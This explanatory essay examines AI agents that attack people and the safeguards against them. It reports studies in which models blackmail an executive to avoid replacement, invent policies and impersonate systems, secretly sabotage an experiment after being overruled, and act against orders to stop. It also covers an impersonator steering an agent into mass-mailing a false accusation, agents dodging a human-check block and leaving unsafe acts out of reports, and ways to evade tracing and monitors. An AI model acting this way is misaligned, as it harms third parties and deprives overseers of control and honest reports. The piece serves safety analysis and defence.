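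Shambaugh also argues that no central actor can shut such agents down. This is true of the OpenClaw program, which runs on people's own computers, but the agent published its attack on GitHub's hosting service and worked through a GitHub account. GitHub could have removed both. Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the account to preserve a public record. Other victims can face the same choice, because removing an attack quickly may also destroy evidence of who was behind it.

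### Forbidding blackmail in writing

The best evidence on whether a more precise rule would have helped comes from experiments on blackmail. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models, all now outdated, from several companies in a fictional firm. Each model managed the firm's email and could send messages without approval. In the main version, the instructions told the model to serve American interests. The model then read that a new executive, Kyle Johnson, planned to replace it that afternoon with a system with different goals, and that he was having an affair. The researchers blocked ways to prevent the replacement without blackmail. For example, the emails implied that colleagues had already tried to change Johnson's mind and that the rest of the board was unreachable.

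Each model went through the scenario 100 times. In another version, the replacement had the same goals as the model, so the only remaining motive was to avoid being replaced.

| Model | Blackmail with conflicting goals and a replacement threat | Blackmail with a replacement threat only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
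| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | About 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | About 0% | About 0% |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone. This supports the idea that an obstacle can provoke an attack. It does not show how often agents would do this at work, because the team had repeatedly revised the scenario to make two Claude models misbehave.

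The researchers then added three prohibitions to the instructions, including one against spreading personal affairs or using them as leverage. Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%. That reduction is large enough to make such a rule worth including, but an operator shouldn't rely on it. The rule named the exact behavior, which makes it far more specific than "Don't be an asshole", and the model still broke it more than a third of the time.

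The goal an operator sets can matter as much as the prohibitions. In a related test, a supposed competitor asked the model for confidential documents. Claude Opus 4 leaked them in 84% of runs when its instructions put individual autonomy first, but in only 2% when they put ethical principles first. This suggests that rewriting the grandiose opening of Rathbun's file might have helped more than adding another rule at the end.

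### Do newer models still do this?

In its research post "Teaching Claude why", which MarketNews reprinted, Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a blackmail rate of zero on the company's original test. Anthropic also warns that training on prompts close to the test can suppress blackmail there without generalizing well to other situations.

Haiku 4.5, the first model with a perfect score, often stated that it was in a test, according to a passage from its safety report that Willison quotes. Anthropic therefore did not trust the model's results on an expanded version of the blackmail suite to predict what it would do in reality. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4, blackmailed much more often in runs where it stated that the situation was real (55%) than in runs where it stated that it was in a test (6.5%).

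A good result on blackmail may also be a poor predictor of other harms. *From 8B to Frontier*, a set of independent tests, describes a model that appeared safe on blackmail but canceled a call to emergency services that a person's life depended on.

Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in 2026 models. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objects to an experiment it has to run, and its managers overrule it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs and interfered openly in eight more. Kimi K2.6 acted secretly once. The other ten models never acted secretly in 200 runs, but most of them sometimes interfered and told the team, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 runs and GPT-5.5 in seven. The researchers caution against using the results as a ranking because they tailored the scenario to particular models. The most encouraging result for people like Shambaugh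 is that most of these agents acted openly, although the agent that attacked him also acted openly and the attack was still harmful.

In another scenario, closer to the maintainer's case, GPT-5.5 worked as an assistant on the laptop of a fictional startup founder who was hiding a $35,000 payment to himself from his investors. In one run, the model found the records and passed the facts to the lawyer handling the startup's closure. After the founder had told it to stop taking actions, it warned the investors not to rely on his figures. Nobody had ordered this damaging statement, but within the story the founder deserved it, and a rule against all such statements would have stopped the model from warning the investors.

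None of these tests measures how often an agent publishes a false or unfair attack on a person who stands in its way, and a blackmail score is only a weak proxy for that.

### Threatening with the truth

Suppose the sales agent discovers that Varnholt really is looking for another job. It emails her privately and threatens to tell her employer unless she buys the software. The statement is true, so neither checking it against a source nor a right to correction would help her. The harm comes from the pressure to buy, which works only while her job search is secret.

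Unlike a blackmailer, the agent that attacked Shambaugh published its post without first offering silence in return for a concession. By then, conceding could have gained him nothing except perhaps the post's removal. He could answer in public, whereas a blackmail victim who did so would reveal the secret. But a blackmail target like Varnholt would know about the threat immediately and could take the email to the police, while the victim of a public attack may not find it for months.

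The two can overlap. In one run of Anthropic's experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.6 told Johnson's wife about his affair instead of threatening him. It posed as an automated security system and invented a company policy that required the message. In another run, Gemini 2.5 Flash told the whole staff. The affair was real in the scenario, so a defense that checked only for falsehoods would have caught at most the invented policy. A blackmailer can also threaten to publish something untrue, as Shambaugh points out, and an AI-generated picture could make that threat more frightening.

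An approval step that covers only public posts would miss the threat to Varnholt, because the agent needs just one private email. The better safeguard is to require approval before the agent contacts anyone outside its task on any channel.

### Finding the account behind an agent

Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable and traceable to their operators. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to trace agents without registering every one in advance. An authorized body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, plants a distinctive signal, called a canary, in something the agent will read, and records when the agent reads it. That body then asks each model provider to search its logs from around that time. If the canary appears in a request to the model, the provider can see which account sent the request.

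In Shambaugh's case, the canary could have been a made-up reference number in a GitHub reply, since the agent regularly checked for mentions of its name. Switching providers would not have protected the operator if the provider whose model processed that reply took part in the search, because one matching request is enough to find the account, even though no provider has a full record of the agent's activity. That provider's records might also contain the operator's instructions, which would help settle whether somebody had ordered the attack.

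A plain code works almost perfectly if the operator doesn't try to evade the search and the text reaches the model intact. In the tests, the providers' side of the system found every code planted in a conversation. An evasive operator can destroy the code by having software rewrite all incoming text. To handle this, Chocron and colleagues use several features of meaning or style, such as an angry tone combined with a certain topic, and count a match when enough of them appear together.

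With five features in a conversation and a threshold of three, the method found 96.4% of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of the others. When the operator's software knew the possible features and replaced those it found, the method's success rate fell to 19.2%. On web pages, the same attack lowered the success rate only from 96.9% to 93.9%, because a page repeats its subject in many places. However, the method also wrongly matched 10.6% of the unmarked pages.

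Using nine features in a conversation made evasion harder. After the rewriting, the method still found 84.7% of the marked conversations. The rewriting also removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers from the messages, so an operator who evades the search this way gets a less capable agent.

The false matches are a serious problem at scale. If 10,000 conversations were active during the search, a rate of 1.5% would produce 150 false matches. A stricter setting with nine features and a threshold of six would reduce this to about 20 but find only 79% of the marked conversations, even without any rewriting. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the result as a list for investigators to review. A provider that closed every account on the list would punish mostly innocent customers.

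The method also has limits that better detection can't remove. It does not cover models that run on the operator's own computer. It works only if providers keep logs and agree to search them, and even then the account may be in a false name. Only an authorized body may start a search, so Shambaugh could not start one himself. That restriction is necessary because a government could otherwise use the method to find a dissident whose agent had criticized it. But somebody would have to decide which bodies qualify and how serious an attack must be, and a rant about a maintainer might not be serious enough.

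### Who would be liable?

Yao uses the attack on Shambaugh as one of four test cases for how courts should divide responsibility when agents cause harm. The approach draws on the law governing contractors and employees. A person who hires an independent contractor sets the goal but not the method, and generally is not liable for wrongs the contractor commits in doing the work. An employer is liable for an employee's wrongs unless the employee abandons the job for their own purposes, which lawyers call a frolic. Yao argues that when an agent chooses a harmful method or goes on the equivalent of a frolic, responsibility should shift toward whoever built or deployed a system that could do so without approval.

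Under this approach, the operator's share of responsibility for the attack on Shambaugh depends on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. A developer or deployer may bear primary responsibility if the system could publish damaging claims without review.

I think this fits a company that sells finished agents better than it fits OpenClaw, which is free software that anyone can reconfigure. The operator chose the models, wrote or neglected the personality file and told the agent not to ask, so most of the responsibility lies with the operator. The comparison with contractors also awkwardly implies that an operator who never looks at an agent's work might owe less, because they control less of it. Yao partly avoids this by counting it against users if they knowingly chose autonomous mode. A California law, AB 316, also prevents anyone who developed,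 modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy alone as a defense.

The operator's conduct after the attack is the hardest to defend. Beforehand, they may have had no reason to expect this agent to attack a person. Once the agent reported the angry reactions, they knew something had gone wrong and could have deleted the post or stopped the agent at any time during the next six days.

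Missing records would not necessarily protect the operator either. Yao proposes that courts draw conclusions against a party that controlled the logs and failed to preserve them. If a court accepted this, the operator would have to produce the messages or risk a finding that they had ordered the attack. But no court has tested the framework, and it would not help Shambaugh collect money from an operator who had none.

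He would have other difficulties in a defamation case even if he learned the operator's name. American law generally protects opinions that do not imply false facts, and much of the post consists of guesses about why he closed the submission, so he would have to rely on the details the agent invented. Varnholt's claim would be stronger, because a court can establish whether her employer dismissed her for fraud.

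## Permission before publishing: the Agents of Chaos experiment

The AI agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh apparently published its post without anyone's approval. The effectiveness of a permission gate depends on which actions it stops and who can approve them. *Agents of Chaos* is a good test case because its agents had no gates and one of them sent an accusation to everyone it could reach.

### An emergency that never happened

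In early 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six OpenClaw agents misbehave. Each agent ran continuously on its own virtual computer, with an email account and access to Discord, a group chat service. The agents could run commands and use their tools without restriction, and they could rewrite their own instructions. Four agents used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

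The study's eleventh case took place after the two weeks. A researcher posed as the operator of an agent named Ash and reported an emergency, saying that someone named Haman Harasha was trying to harm the operator and all Jews. The researcher told Ash to warn all its email contacts and to ask other agents to write about the man on Moltbook, the social network for agents. Ash didn't detect the impersonation. It emailed its whole contact list and some other people, and also tried to post about the man on Moltbook. The post failed only because Moltbook had temporarily suspended Ash's account for an unrelated reason. Within minutes, several recipients of the email were asking about it.

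The accused was almost certainly fictional, because "Haman Harasha" is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", the villain of the biblical Book of Esther, who plots to kill the Jews of the Persian Empire. A model might recognize the name, so an ordinary name would have made a better test.

This was an instructed attack, but the instruction came from someone other than the operator. The operator would have been a victim too, since the emails came from his agent and recipients would naturally have blamed him.

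### What six agents can show

One success proves that an agent with these permissions can spread a false accusation on a stranger's orders, but it does not show how often this would happen. The researchers were looking for weaknesses and did not try to estimate failure rates. Several of them tried and failed to impersonate an operator before one succeeded, and they did not document every failed attempt.

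Agents in the study also refused some harmful requests. One would not forge the sender's address on an email, even when the researcher insisted that it was only an exercise. In another test, an agent decoded instructions for other agents hidden in a fake system announcement and refused to post the announcement. An operator could not have predicted from these refusals that Ash would send the accusation, which is a good reason not to rely on the model's judgment alone.

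The study offers less evidence about instrumental attacks, because people prompted most of what the agents did. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) tested how agents react to ordinary errors when nobody is trying to mislead them. In one test, GPT-5 had to open a file on a researcher's website, but the page was missing. In one agent program, the model at least planned to contact third parties in 65 of 120 runs, although nobody had asked it to. In another program, it never did. The emails were simulated and the test did not concern accusations, but it shows that the software around a model can make a large difference to whether it tries to contact people.

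### Six gates, and what each would have done

A permission gate works only if the agent can't remove it. An instruction to ask before sending email is not a gate, because Ash could rewrite its own instruction files. A lock on its email program might not have been enough either, since agents in the study sometimes got around obstacles by writing their own small programs. The gate has to be somewhere the agent can't access, such as the email service or a separate program that holds the passwords.

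The simplest safeguard lets an agent draft a message but not send it without its operator's approval. Ash's real operator would have found a mass email about an emergency he had never reported, and would almost certainly have deleted it. But this assumes that the request for approval reached him. If Ash had asked in the conversation where it received the order, the impostor who gave the order would have approved the email.

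Anyone who orders or approves a message should therefore have to prove their identity, and the model should not judge that proof. OpenClaw gives the model text naming its owner, but the model cannot verify who is writing to it. Software can instead send the request to a phone that the operator registered in advance and require a fingerprint. According to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026), OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, already have users approve purchases with a face or fingerprint scan. Ash would have sent nothing if it had needed the same proof before contacting other people.

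The proof must also come from a source other than the account in doubt. In another test, a researcher emailed two agents, claimed to be their real operator, and said an impostor had taken over his accounts. The agents rightly refused to obey, but they settled the matter by messaging one of those accounts.

A third gate depends on who will receive the message. Nylas' *Outbound restrictions for Agent Accounts* (2026) describes an email service that can block any message an agent tries to send to someone outside a vetted list. A list of Ash's contacts would have let most of the accusation through, because those contacts were its main audience. A rule about audience size would have worked better. For example, the agent could write freely to up to three known people, but would need approval for larger groups, strangers and public posts. That would have stopped both the mass email and the attempt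 to post on Moltbook, again provided the request reached the real operator. The rule should include strangers because a single email accusing Ilse Varnholt of fraud could harm her if it went to her employer.

Limits on volume are a weaker safeguard. Rules like those OneCLI offers can cap how much an agent does, but a cap on messages would have counted one email to Ash's whole contact list as a single message. A cap of ten recipients an hour would have kept the email from most of the list at first. Neither cap would have stopped a public post, which counts as one item no matter how many people read it.

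Another option is to hold each message for, say, half an hour, alert the operator, and send it unless he objects. This could have stopped Ash if its operator had been awake and looked at the alert. Recipients noticed the problem within minutes, but they can't raise the alarm about an email that is still being held. The delay also makes recall reliable, because the sender usually can't get an email back after delivery.

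The last measure is a log of who gave the order, what the agent drafted, who approved it and who received it. The log would not have stopped the accusation, but it would have let Ash's operator send a correction to exactly the people who received it. The surrounding software should write the log, because agents do not reliably report their own actions. In the tests by Jha and colleagues, agents left half of their unsafe behavior out of their reports to users.

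### What agents must ask before sending

OpenClaw, as the researchers ran it in February 2026, let operators allow agents to act without approval. The study's agents answered routine emails on their own and were supposed to consult their operators about suspicious ones, but this depended on the model identifying those emails as suspicious.

Consumer agents come with more controls, although many are optional. Users of Dots decide what their agent may do on its own and can add custom rules, and a separate check runs before the agent acts, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). For apps connected to ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists sending an email, message or comment among the actions that may need additional review. The system can also deny some requests without letting the user approve them. With workspace agents,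 which teams share, the user can require approval before the agent sends an email, according to OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT*.

The French company Mistral has a stricter rule. According to its *Safety and approvals*, its agent, Work, asks for approval before it sends, posts, changes or deletes anything in an outside system. This is the safer starting point for people an agent might write about, but it also gives users the most approval requests.

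Meta's agent, Muse, needs separate approval for every purchase, even if the user has already connected the store and saved a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Muse seems less strict about messages in an incident that Sood (2026) describes in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*. A man using Muse to sell something on Facebook Marketplace reported that it had agreed on a price, given the buyer his address and arranged a pickup without his realizing that anyone was coming. Meta was investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used one that he had granted earlier. If he had granted it, the permission check technically worked, but he didn't understand what he had allowed.

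Companies have a reason to guard payments most closely, because an unwanted purchase hurts a customer, who will complain and want a refund. A false accusation mainly hurts somebody else, who may not know which agent sent it. From the accused person's point of view, though, sending a message should be guarded at least as closely as buying a television.

### Rules where agents publish

Websites and projects can set their own checks on what they accept, and these don't depend on the operator's cooperation. Matplotlib's rule that a person must understand each contribution protects the project's code, but it could not prevent the attack on Shambaugh, because the agent published the attack on its own website.

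The company hosting that website could have done more. GitHub's terms of service have long barred automated sign-ups, but they allow a person to set up a "machine account" and take responsibility for what it does, without requiring that person to read its posts first. Steele reports that some retailers and service providers ban agents altogether.

A ban on agents works only if they can be recognized. In *Agents of Chaos*, an online archive of research papers blocked one agent's download by requiring proof that the visitor was human. A second agent suggested another address for the same archive, and the download went through.

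A hosting site does not need to identify agents if its rule concerns the text of a post. It could have a moderator check any post from a new account that accuses a named private person of a crime before the post appears. This would slow down human attackers too, but it would delay honest accusations, and a large site would need many moderators.

### Two hundred approvals a day

Experience with coding agents suggests that asking a person about everything is not the most cautious policy. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Most of these commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading. But the same users reject 39% of Claude Code's proposed plans, and 62% have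 at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

Anthropic also ran a more direct test, hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in replacing the prompts. Still, the decline fits the common experience of paying less attention to warnings after seeing many of them.

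Suppose an agent produces 200 outgoing items a day, one of which is a public post that falsely accuses somebody. The operator could review all 200 items before they go out, or only the four public posts that name a person. Assume that reviewers catch a harmful item as often as the testers caught a dangerous command, which was 17% of the time during the first 50 prompts and 5% after that. If the harmful item is equally likely to appear at any point in the day, an operator who reviews everything has about an 8% chance of catching it (0.25 × 17% + 0.75 × 5%).

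| What the operator approves | Prompts a day | Time a day | Chance of catching the harmful post | Harmful posts published in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, 15 seconds each | 200 | 50 minutes | 8% | About 28 |
| Public posts that name a person, 15 seconds each | 4 | 1 minute | 17% | About 25 |
| The same posts, 5 minutes each, checking the claims | 4 | 20 minutes | 80% (assumed) | 6 |

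Asking less often roughly doubles the operator's chance of catching a harmful post, but on its own it still lets most of them through. The main benefit is that the operator has time to check each claim properly. The 80% is a guess, and it applies only if the operator spends the saved time checking. Otherwise, the second row applies.

The narrow rule would have covered Ash's attempted post but not its mass email, which was not public. Extending the rule to messages sent to strangers and large groups would close that gap. If this raised the number of prompts from 4 to 12 a day, checking them carefully would take an hour. Software must also recognize when a text is about a person it doesn't name. For example, everyone in the discussion would know who "the maintainer who closed my submission" was.

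### Letting software approve

The alternative is to have a second model review the agent's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, file reads and other low-risk actions go ahead without review. For the rest, a fast filter that leans toward blocking makes a yes-or-no decision, and the reviewer reasons at more length about any action the filter flags. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the proposed action. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from it because they could lead it to a bad decision. It also hides the web pages and files the agent has read, which could contain planted instructions.

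This reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had shown the testers. In an earlier evaluation, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user allowed. If the 89% and 0.4% rates held for the 200 outgoing items, the reviewer would release about three harmful posts in 30 days and block less than one harmless item a day. That is better than any result in the table, and the reviewer takes none of the operator's time.

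The figures probably don't apply to accusations, which are harder to judge than a command that deletes a database. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. Yao describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He had wanted it to contact people, but had not consented to spending that money.

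The problem would have been worse with Ash, because a reviewer that looked for the operator's consent would have found an explicit order from someone who appeared to be the operator. The reviewer would have needed either a reliable identity check or a rule that no order could override. Anthropic's system supports such rules, so an organization could forbid its agents from sending accusations to a mailing list, no matter who asks.

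The reviewer also lacks the evidence it needs to check facts. If the sales agent accuses Varnholt of fraud after reading the letter that says she resigned, a reviewer that can't see the letter will miss the contradiction. Showing it the letter would fix this but would again expose the reviewer to planted instructions.

Automatic review is nevertheless replacing human approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that OpenAI introduced for its coding agent in April. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several of its plans. For messages about people, it is probably best to have software review everything and humans review only the few that could damage someone. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* already does something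 similar. He uses auto mode for all his own coding, but when Claude Code reviews other people's code for him, he looks at each review himself.

### What approval cannot fix

An approver can stop a hallucination only by checking the facts. Suppose the sales agent drafts a newsletter containing an invented sentence about Varnholt's dismissal. The agent's operator has never met her, the sentence reads well, and nothing about it looks dangerous. In Mata v. Avianca, an American case that Yao discusses, lawyers filed a brief citing court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. They were responsible for the brief's accuracy but had not checked whether the opinions existed.

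A better approval request would list every damaging claim about a person next to the passage that supports it, or next to a note that there is none. The operator would then know, before approving, that the accusation of fraud has no source. The operator would still miss a claim based on a false web page unless they also questioned the source.

No safeguard under the operator's control can stop an operator who wants the attack. Varnholt's former business partner would approve his agent's five fake reviews immediately, and a fingerprint check would only confirm that he had approved them. He could also raise the limits, shorten the delay and delete the log. Only someone else's controls could stop him, such as the provider's monitoring of his account or a rule on the review site.
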